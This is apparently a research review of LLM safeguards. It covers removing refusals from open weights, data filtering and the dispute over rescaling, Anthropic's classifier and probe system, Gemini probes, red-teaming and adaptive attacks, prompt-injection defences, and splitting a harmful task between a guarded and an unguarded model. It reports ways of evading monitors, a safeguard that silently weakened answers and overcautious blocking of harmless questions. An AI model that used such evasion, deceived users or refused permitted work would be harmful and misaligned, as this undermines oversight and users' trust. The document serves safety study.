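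The measure is rough. A model that knew nothing but answered every question would still score about 0.25 by guessing, because the test is four-way multiple choice. A model may also do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in WMDP. Both families had only ordinary safeguards, so the results don't apply to models trained to resist tampering.

An operator can also remove a model's refusals by accident. After further training on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, Llama-3.1 8B complied with 86% of the biological requests, though it had previously refused practically all of them. Anyone who adapts an open model for a new purpose needs to retest its refusals afterwards.

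Few developers publish results for versions of their models with the safeguards removed. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that safety tests often cover only the original model, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful purposes as a test before release. OpenAI found that the retrained versions did not reach its threshold for high capability.

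### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to make the safeguards in open weights harder to remove. One approach simulates an attacker during training. The developer repeatedly retrains a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how much harmful ability returns, and adjusts the original so that less returns the next time. Another approach, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text produces scrambled activations, which give the later layers little usable information.

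Developers of safeguards built into open weights often report that their methods survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have found much less resistance. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods last for several hundred training steps in such tests, and many last for only dozens. When a method lasts longer, the model tends to lose general knowledge and fluency.

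The two sets of results differ because a defence designed around one simulated attack may fail when the attacker changes a few settings, and the attacker can try as many variations as their resources allow. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that two prominent methods, TAR and SEAM, have proved brittle in this way. It adds that nobody had previously tested them against attacks that involve no retraining.

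Defences such as INSEP are designed to resist suppression of the refusal direction, not retraining. Anyone with the weights can try either attack, so a safeguard has to withstand both to offer much protection.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect the underlying problem is that these methods are applied after the model has learned the dangerous material. Later training seems to hide this knowledge more than erase it, so a little retraining can bring it back.

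### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested the alternative of keeping the material out of the training data. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and removed documents about biological threats from the training data of the others.

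The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of terms taken from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms was kept, so more than 90% of documents took little computation and needed no further check. In the second stage, a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples classified the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

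The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the list had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. This must have removed a lot of harmless biology text, but the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so a score above 25% doesn't necessarily show that a model knows the material. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. In a second test, the model never saw the options side by side, so it couldn't compare them.

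Before any tampering, the filtered models and the circuit-breaking models were about equally effective at keeping knowledge of biological threats out of their answers. The filtered models were more resistant to further training. They still had little of this knowledge after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times the training that earlier defences could withstand. Training on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models any more of this knowledge, since ordinary text does not cover the subject.

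In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The longest runs took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors, and someone who can afford that can probably afford more. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting suitable training material could be the real obstacle. Producing the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and they are only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Collecting truly dangerous material would require more expertise, though nobody has established how much of that material an attacker would need.

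Filtering also has gaps that more training data can't explain:

- A filtered model can use dangerous information that someone places in its input, such as a scientific paper. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defences tested held up when the researchers combined retraining with supplied documents.
- Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist tampering better than others, probably because being abusive requires no specialised facts.

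Results from other developers are mixed as well. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has produced durable safeguards when it covered whole areas of science, but not when it covered narrower topics. They also report that one version of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. It is also unclear how to filter subjects such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

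The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. Filtering training data can't replace refusals or guidance, because a model trained on filtered data may contain little information about pathogens and still write a convincing threat or a fraudulent email.

### A dispute over what causes the resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) offer a different explanation for these results in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the filtered models relearned slowly because of how their weights happened to be scaled, and that the missing knowledge may have had little effect.

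A model's parameterisation is the particular set of numbers that represents it. Different sets can produce identical outputs and still learn at different speeds. Suppose a tiny model multiplies two weights, a and b. With a = 2 and b = 2 the output is 4, and with a = 8 and b = 0.5 it is also 4. In training, each weight changes in proportion to its effect on the output, which is b for the first weight and a for the second. For a small step, the output therefore moves by an amount proportional to

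a² + b²

This is 8 for the first pair and 64.25 for the second. A user can't tell the two versions apart, but the second learns about eight times as fast.

Large language models allow similar rescaling. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the models from *Deep Ignorance* without changing their outputs, then trained them on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. They sped up training for the filtered model and slowed it for the unfiltered one. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives a median.

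| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous material. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once the comparison takes scaling into account.

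They also prove a more general point. One might hope that if a model contains no information about a harmful skill, it must take a long time to learn it. This doesn't follow. Take a model with a single weight a, which responds to an input x (either 1 or −1) with ax, and suppose the harmful skill is to respond with x. At a = 0 the response is always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. The error is

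½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model has the skill. No test of how much information a model contains can therefore guarantee, by itself, that relearning will be slow.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a guarantee. In the example, the input already contains the answer and the model has to learn only a single number. Thousands of separate facts about pathogens are harder to learn, because a model can't deduce most of them from what it already knows. Rosati and colleagues also say that filtering can still slow an attack.

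Rosati and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence than their conclusion suggests. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on new questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has trained on. That difference is too uncertain to settle the matter, since it comes from only 100 new questions and three runs. They also argue that a fair test must allow the attacker the fastest-learning version of a model, but they gave this advantage only to the filtered model, and the unfiltered model might have learned faster with it too.

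The experiment used the full set of biology questions, including those that a model can answer by picking the longest option. The filtered model scored 45.3% on new questions, almost exactly what it would score by always picking the longest option, so some of what the models learned in 293 steps could have been how to take the test. The experiment was also far shorter than the original one, which ran for 10,000 steps on scientific text.

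A better experiment would repeat the original long training runs, with both models rescaled to learn as fast as possible and with questions that can't be guessed from the options. If the filtered model still lagged far behind, the missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If it caught up, the resistance measured in 2025 would have come mostly from scaling and would offer little protection, because anyone with the weights can rescale them with almost no effort. Until someone runs this experiment, the measured resistance of 10,000 steps applies only to the models as released.

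### What the institutional assessments say

The main assessments agree that users of open-weight models can easily disable safeguards outside the weights. Casper and colleagues call external filters valuable to release with an open model but trivial for its users to disable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says much the same and makes resistance to tampering a research goal. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, states that weight holders can "trivially disable or bypass" add-on safeguards, but says these still have some uses. Z.AI releases open-weight models itself, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

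This conclusion follows from where the safeguards are, so it needs little experimental support. The assessments of filtering depend much more on evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. The framework calls filtering one of the most durable defences currently available.

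These endorsements are not independent. The tenfold figure matches the result in *Deep Ignorance*, whose two lead authors are also listed first on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Casper also gave feedback on the framework. If the objection by Rosati and colleagues holds up, it will weaken all the endorsements. The assessments acknowledge other limits of filtering, including the problem of information supplied in the input.

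They draw similar practical conclusions. A developer can't recall published weights, so the decision to release them has to rest on what the model could do if someone misused it. The framework recommends full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions modified by others. For riskier models, it suggests releasing in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access through its own servers, and released the weights last.

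### One skilled remover can serve many users

The cost of removing a safeguard matters less if only one person has to pay it. The framework divides the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers:

| Tier | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run existing software and use published jailbreaks, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Make limited changes to a model on a single powerful machine |
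| Professional teams | Retrain a model fully and build systems around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the developer's |

Someone in a higher tier can remove the safeguards from a model's weights and publish the altered model. Ordinary users who can't remove the safeguards themselves can then download it like any other model. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

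Suppose 1,000 people are able to strip a model and each has a 1 in 500 chance of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If only 50 people could overcome a more durable safeguard, the chance would fall to about 10%. Tamper resistance can therefore be worthwhile without being unbreakable, as long as it greatly reduces the number of people who can overcome it. Guidance doesn't offer this benefit, because even ordinary users can run the model without it.

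A stripped model's size still limits who can use it. According to the framework, the risk from the largest open models is likely to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because these models need expensive hardware. That limit disappears if someone runs the stripped model on their own servers and lets others use it over the internet.

Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can ban and remove versions altered for harmful purposes, but Casper and colleagues note that the sites struggle to identify these versions reliably among so many models. Removing a listing also doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, and restrictions on the original model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

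## Protection when the provider runs the model

The provider of a hosted model runs the decoding loop, so a user can't switch a guidance layer off, reverse it or tamper with the model underneath. To get a harmful answer, the user has to find a prompt that works while the layer is running.

The provider also keeps options that the developer of an open model loses on release. It can limit repeated attempts, close accounts and update the layer for everyone at once. It can also give different users different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one set of weights offered in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Vetted partners get Mythos 5 without the relevant safeguards.

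This protection depends on keeping the weights secret. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anyone with a stolen copy can leave out the safeguards as easily as someone who has downloaded an open model.

### Interface options that return some control

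Some providers let developers do more than send prompts, and several of these options give them back some of the control they lose when the provider runs the model.

One option is to add a fixed number to a chosen token's score, as the simplest kind of guidance does. In the earlier example with "cat", "ball" and "car", guidance lowered the score of "cat" by 2, so a user who could raise it by 2 would restore the original probabilities. At a temperature of 1, adding b to a token's score multiplies its odds against every other token by exp(b). The exponential rule also multiplies odds, so a large enough adjustment can outweigh it. A filter that bars tokens is harder to undo this way, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. The user's adjustment is also less precise than guidance, because it stays the same at every position while guidance responds to the text.

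An interface that reports token probabilities reveals less, but it shows an attacker how much more likely a refusal was than the alternatives, which makes searching for a jailbreak more efficient.

Another option lets the user write the first words of the answer. An attacker can use it to exploit the main weakness of ordinary refusal training, so a provider that offers it needs a safety layer that works on the whole answer, unlike SafeDecoding.

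Fine-tuning access gives the user back the most control. The user uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. This changes the weights, although the user never holds them, and even harmless examples can undo refusals, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with Llama-3.1 8B. The provider can keep running its guidance on the new copy, but the guidance may no longer suit it. Steering vectors and value classifiers depend on the model's activations, which the training has altered. A safety expert made from the original model will differ from the copy both in caution and in what the user taught the copy. The provider therefore has to retest the guidance on every fine-tuned copy, and may have to rebuild it.

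### A probe and a classifier on Claude

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, is the best-documented safeguard that runs alongside a hosted model. It detects and blocks harmful exchanges but does not guide the model's choice of words.

Its predecessor, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", written rules for what the model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation.

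*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when checked without the question. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. Because the size of the loss varied, attackers may find disguises that reduce capability less.

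The new system starts with a linear probe, a very small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token. The system then smooths these scores so that a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so one score of 8 among fifteen scores of −1 would give −0.44.

If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the question and the answer so far together. The system then combines the two scores:

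z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a total above 0, and the probe gives 1.0. If the classifier gives −2.0, the total is −0.35 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives 3.0, the total is 1.90 and the system blocks the exchange. A false alarm from the probe uses some computation but usually doesn't interrupt the user. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

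The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe also makes different mistakes from the separate classifier, and in tests on recorded jailbreaks, the two together caught more than a pair of separate classifiers did.

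### Red-teaming, refusals and cost

Anthropic tested the system by paying red-teamers, people who try to break a safeguard so that its developer can fix it. It offered them rewards of up to $35,000 for getting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

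The researchers compared four designs. The table gives costs relative to their own version of the earlier system.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
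| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The published abstracts give different figures because they describe different designs. An earlier abstract for the ICLR conference reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 queries, which match the two-stage design without a probe. The full paper and the final conference version describe the design with a probe and report a 40-fold reduction, a refusal rate of 0.05% and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Both reductions are relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs.

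The saving is large and well supported. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with the reported reduction to 3.5% of the original 23.7%, which is about 0.8%.

The improvement in security is less certain, because one vulnerability is too few to estimate a reliable rate. If the final system were as easy to break as the earliest one, red-teamers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate of the two-stage design without a probe, that chance would be 48%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although red-teamers learn from their failures. The protected Claude model also differed between rounds, and the questions and rewards changed partway through.

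A universal jailbreak is one that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. No participant in the paid programme found one for the final system or for the two-stage design without a probe. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find one for the design without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the programme's result doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak for the final system.

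Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% published for the original system to 0.05%. The fall is only about a third if the starting point is the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the original system. The 0.05% also counts every request the new system would have refused, including any it should have refused.

That rate comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and does not apply to later models with stricter rules. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the safeguards passed the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 (Understanding AI, *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Anthropic had put coverage ahead of precision so that it could release the model sooner. In August it cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked work in areas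 such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

A provider can tighten a hosted safeguard just as quickly. Fable 5's system card described its cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Within weeks, a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will block new ones.

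### What this says about guidance

Constitutional Classifiers++ doesn't change the next-token probabilities, so its results aren't direct evidence that guidance works. Cunningham and colleagues suggest future work in which the classifier's signals would influence which tokens are chosen.

The results do support the assumption, common to many guidance methods, that activations contain a usable signal of harm even when skilled people try to hide it. CAST's condition, AlphaSteer's matrix and the classifier in value-filtered decoding all act on this signal directly, whereas Anthropic's system mostly uses its probe to determine when to consult a stronger classifier. If the system refused everything the probe escalated, it would refuse about 110 times as many exchanges as it does now.

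The probe also measures something different from the value function. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one of them later becomes harmful. If both continuations are equally likely, V for that opening is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues want the probe to rate the opening as harmless, because nothing harmful has appeared yet. They therefore weight the training error at each token t by

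wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where z is the probe's smoothed score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. At τ = 1, a token with a score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2, so training hardly penalises the probe for rating the early part of a harmful answer as harmless. This makes it good at noticing when to stop an answer. It would be less useful for choosing between continuations that are all still harmless but lead to different endings, as a value function does.

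Anthropic has also documented steering in a hosted model, to limit help with building competing language models rather than to refuse dangerous requests. According to the first version of the Fable 5 system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Fable 5 would become less effective on requests for such help through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without informing the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

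Researchers objected strongly, and the next day Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Willison also quotes the company telling *WIRED*, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Fable 5 now passes such requests to an Opus model and tells the user. The original card didn't specify how much the safeguard would rely on steering or how well steering performed, so the case shows that a provider considered steering practical in production, but not that it was effective.

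The dispute also shows a disadvantage of guidance for honest users. They may trust a quietly weakened answer, whereas after a visible block they could rephrase the request or complain. But visible blocks also help attackers by revealing which prompts have failed. Fable 5's programming interface even reports the category of the refusal.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a fixed collection of jailbreaks against a defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows something about the defence or observes its responses, and changes the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Anyone determined to misuse a hosted model can do the same, so adaptive tests better measure how much protection the defence gives.

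Defenses can score perfectly on static tests. *FineSteer* (2026), which builds a separate steering vector for each request, stopped every attack of three known types on all three models tested. Older methods with one fixed vector did worse against attacks written in cipher or code, because researchers had computed the vector from attacks in ordinary text. FineSteer's perfect scores cover only those three types, and an attacker who had seen those attacks fail would try something else.

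Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows how much a detector's results depend on the test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put probes of this kind into production. Like Anthropic's, they are detectors and don't guide the model's decoding. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each detector missed. For the last column, another language model rewrote each request as part of a story, and the researchers kept only the versions that drew a harmful response.

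| Detector | Plain requests | Very long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a classifier | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens pull the average down. Suppose each harmless token scores −1 and ten harmful ones score 5 each. The average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens, which raises an alarm, but falls to −0.94 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which does not. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which is 5 in both cases if the harmful tokens are consecutive.

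The selected probe missed more than 40% of the requests rewritten as stories, though it would look excellent if tested only on known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten requests "adaptive", which is rather generous because the rewriting model made one attempt per request and received no feedback from the probe. An earlier version with feedback worked no better. Another probe missed only 3.9% of the rewritten requests, but it raised false alarms on 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

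Few guidance methods have been tested against an adaptive attacker. AlphaSteer was, but only in a short automated search. *CounterSteer* (2026) went further in testing a steering defence for AI agents, which use tools such as email on a user's behalf. The defence protects against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The main tests used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

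The defence blocked every adaptive attempt to hijack the agent's tools, but it did much worse when the attacker tried to alter the details of an action. With 48 attempts at each of 18 test cases, the attacker succeeded in 13 cases, and about 30% of individual attempts worked. If every case had been equally easy, 48 independent attempts at each would almost certainly have broken all 18, so the defence must protect some cases much better than others. The strongest attacks were worded more mildly than the examples the researchers used to compute the steering direction. Every other runtime defence they tested had the same weakness.

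Eighteen cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and prompt injection differs from a user's own jailbreak. But static tests miss this kind of failure. SafeDecoding and value-filtered decoding have had no test comparable to Anthropic's 1,736 hours of red-teaming, so their low attack success rates are best read as results against the particular attacks tested.

Most of the guidance experiments also used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which may make the protection look better than it would be on a leading hosted model. A small model often can't follow an elaborately disguised request, so attacks that rely on such disguises fail even without a safeguard. Claude Opus 4 could still answer about a third to a half of hard science questions while working through them. But a larger model may also represent harm more clearly, which would help the defence. Only adaptive tests on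 larger models can show which effect is stronger.

### Combining a guarded model with an unguarded one

Even a safeguard that no single prompt can defeat leaves another route to misuse. Someone may want to complete a task that a strong hosted model refuses and that an unguarded open model is too weak to do. They can divide the task into questions that look harmless, put those to the strong model, and use the weak one to combine the answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps. They define the gain as

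Δ = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone.

The test had 50 multiple-choice biology questions. The researchers selected them from 4,800 machine-written candidates, keeping questions that safety-trained models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that several strong models without extensive safety training answered the same way. The weak partner was Qwen2.5 7B, which scored close to guessing on its own. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

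| Hosted model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tried | Combined with the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the older models, but the combination still reached about 51%. GPT-5 refused nearly all the original questions but answered 48% of the smaller ones. On the models that refused less, an ordinary jailbreak worked about as well as the combination, or better.

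The table makes the gain look larger than it is. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model can score below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. For GPT-5, the gain is about 26 points over guessing, compared with 49 points over asking directly. The researchers also chose questions that weak models fail, which leaves the most room for a strong model to help. They treated the answer that models agreed on as correct, without having experts check it. Multiple-choice questions are much easier than carrying out a dangerous project. All the hosted models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

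Better guidance would do little about this, because its designers want it to leave harmless requests alone, and each of the smaller questions is harmless on its own. When Brown and colleagues plotted Llama 3 8B's activations for the different kinds of prompt, jailbreaks lay close to the refused questions, but most of the smaller questions lay among harmless ones. A condition like CAST's relies on activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the smaller questions would probably not meet it.

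The provider has a better chance of detecting misuse if it looks at many requests from the same user. Brown and colleagues found such tracking promising, though a user can try to avoid it by switching accounts. It also requires a way to assess conversations cheaply enough to cover all of them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations. After each response, Claude records whether the conversation seems harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it.

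On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. They falsely flagged 1% of the rest. The stronger classifier can be wrong, so these figures measure agreement with it more than accuracy. Since June 2026, the assessments have also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But they cover only what passes through Claude, and a misuser can run the open model privately and combine the answers there.

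## Protection when the operator of an open model wants it

A hospital may run an open model on its own servers so that patient records never leave the building. A school may run one to work offline or in a language that commercial providers neglect. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists such uses among the main benefits of open weights. These operators want a safe model, and their users can only send text, so it matters little that someone with the weights could remove the guidance. How much protection a layer adds and how hard it is to install are more important, because a school or hospital seldom has a safety team.

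### Edited and uncensored models

An operator may want to correct a fact in a model without retraining it. ROME, a method from 2022, does this by changing the weights that store the fact. Banerjee and colleagues used ROME to edit Llama-2 7B, then tested SafeInfer and SafeDecoding on the edited model. The table gives the attack success rates. In the last row, the questions are worded so that the model answers in the form of instructions, which gets past its refusals far more often.

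| Test set | Original | Edited | Edited, SafeDecoding | Edited, SafeInfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 13.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 24.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| HarmEval | 12.7% | 18.2% | 2.2% | 0% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 43.6% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.9% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| TechHazardQA, as instructions | 86.2% | 88.3% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

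Both methods worked well on the edited model. But editing had not clearly damaged its safety, since attack success fell on three test sets and rose on the others. The experiment therefore shows that guidance still works after an edit, but is weaker evidence that it can repair damage. SafeInfer's perfect score on HarmEval is also weak evidence, because the researchers drew SafeInfer's training questions from the same collection.

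Some open models, such as Dolphin (based on Llama-2 7B), hardly refuse at all because their developers set out to make them "uncensored". Xu and colleagues instructed Dolphin to refuse and trained its safety expert on those answers. They also tested Falcon-7B, which isn't deliberately uncensored but answered most harmful requests. These are the attack success rates, measured by checking responses for refusal phrases.

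| Requests | Falcon, unguided | Falcon, SafeDecoding | Dolphin, unguided | Dolphin, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, no jailbreak | 80% | 18% | 90% | 66% |
| HEx-PHI, no jailbreak | 55% | 16% | 89% | 51% |
| Jailbreak templates from the web | 62% | 8% | 89% | 44% |
| DeepInception | 96% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues call SafeDecoding effective on Dolphin, but the guided model still complies with half to two thirds of plainly harmful requests, which few operators would accept. GPT-4's harm ratings look somewhat better. The average on AdvBench fell from 3.44 to 1.84 out of 5, so many of the answers without a refusal phrase must have been mild, but the average under DeepInception rose from 3.04 to 3.60. Attack success for GCG fell from 96% to 24%, though some of that drop may reflect a weaker attack, because the guided model faced attack strings made for Llama 2.

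The difference between Falcon and Dolphin fits Zhang and colleagues' finding with contrastive decoding that guidance strengthens a tendency to refuse but can't easily create one. An operator who can choose is better off starting with a model that already refuses.

### Models fine-tuned for a profession

Fine-tuning a model for a particular job is more likely to cause trouble. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards this way and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. It can be severe, as it was for Llama-3.1 8B in the safety-gap tests.

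Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InferAligner*, tested steering on versions of Llama-2 7B that they had fine-tuned for finance, medicine and mathematics. They started from the base model, so these versions had never learned to refuse. The researchers took the steering vector from the chat version of Llama 2, which had. The program adds this vector only if

a · s + b > 0

where a is the fine-tuned model's activation at the end of the request, s is its own average difference between harmful and harmless requests, and b sets the threshold. The fine-tuned model's activations thus determine when to steer, and the chat model supplies the direction.

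The table compares these versions with three alternatives. It gives attack success rates for plain harmful requests and for jailbreaks, and the model's accuracy on its intended task.

| Measure | Fine-tuned from the base model | Same, with 100 safe answers added to the training data | Fine-tuned from the base model, with InferAligner | Fine-tuned from the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, plain requests | 38.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
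| Finance, jailbreaks | 48.2% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Finance, accuracy | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 93.7% |
| Medicine, plain requests | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Medicine, jailbreaks | 21.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Medicine, accuracy | 42.7% | 40.1% | 42.7% | 40.6% |
| Mathematics, plain requests | 36.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Mathematics, jailbreaks | 42.2% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 39.0% | 36.7% | 39.0% | 36.8% |

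InferAligner has the best safety scores, but an operator could get nearly the same protection by fine-tuning the chat model in the first place. Doing so lowered accuracy by about two points in medicine and mathematics and needed no extra layer. InferAligner's scores also make it look somewhat better than it is. The harmful test requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied the examples for the vectors. The accuracy tests used ordinary professional questions, which don't resemble harmful requests, so they don't test whether the model would refuse a nurse who asks about lethal doses.

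In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked with models that had refusal training before they were fine-tuned. One was a medical version of the Llama-2 7B chat model. It still refused every plain AdvBench request in their test, but GCG attacks succeeded 31% of the time. Xu and colleagues had measured 32% for the original chat model, so the medical training may have done little harm to its safety, though the two tests used different prompts and judges.

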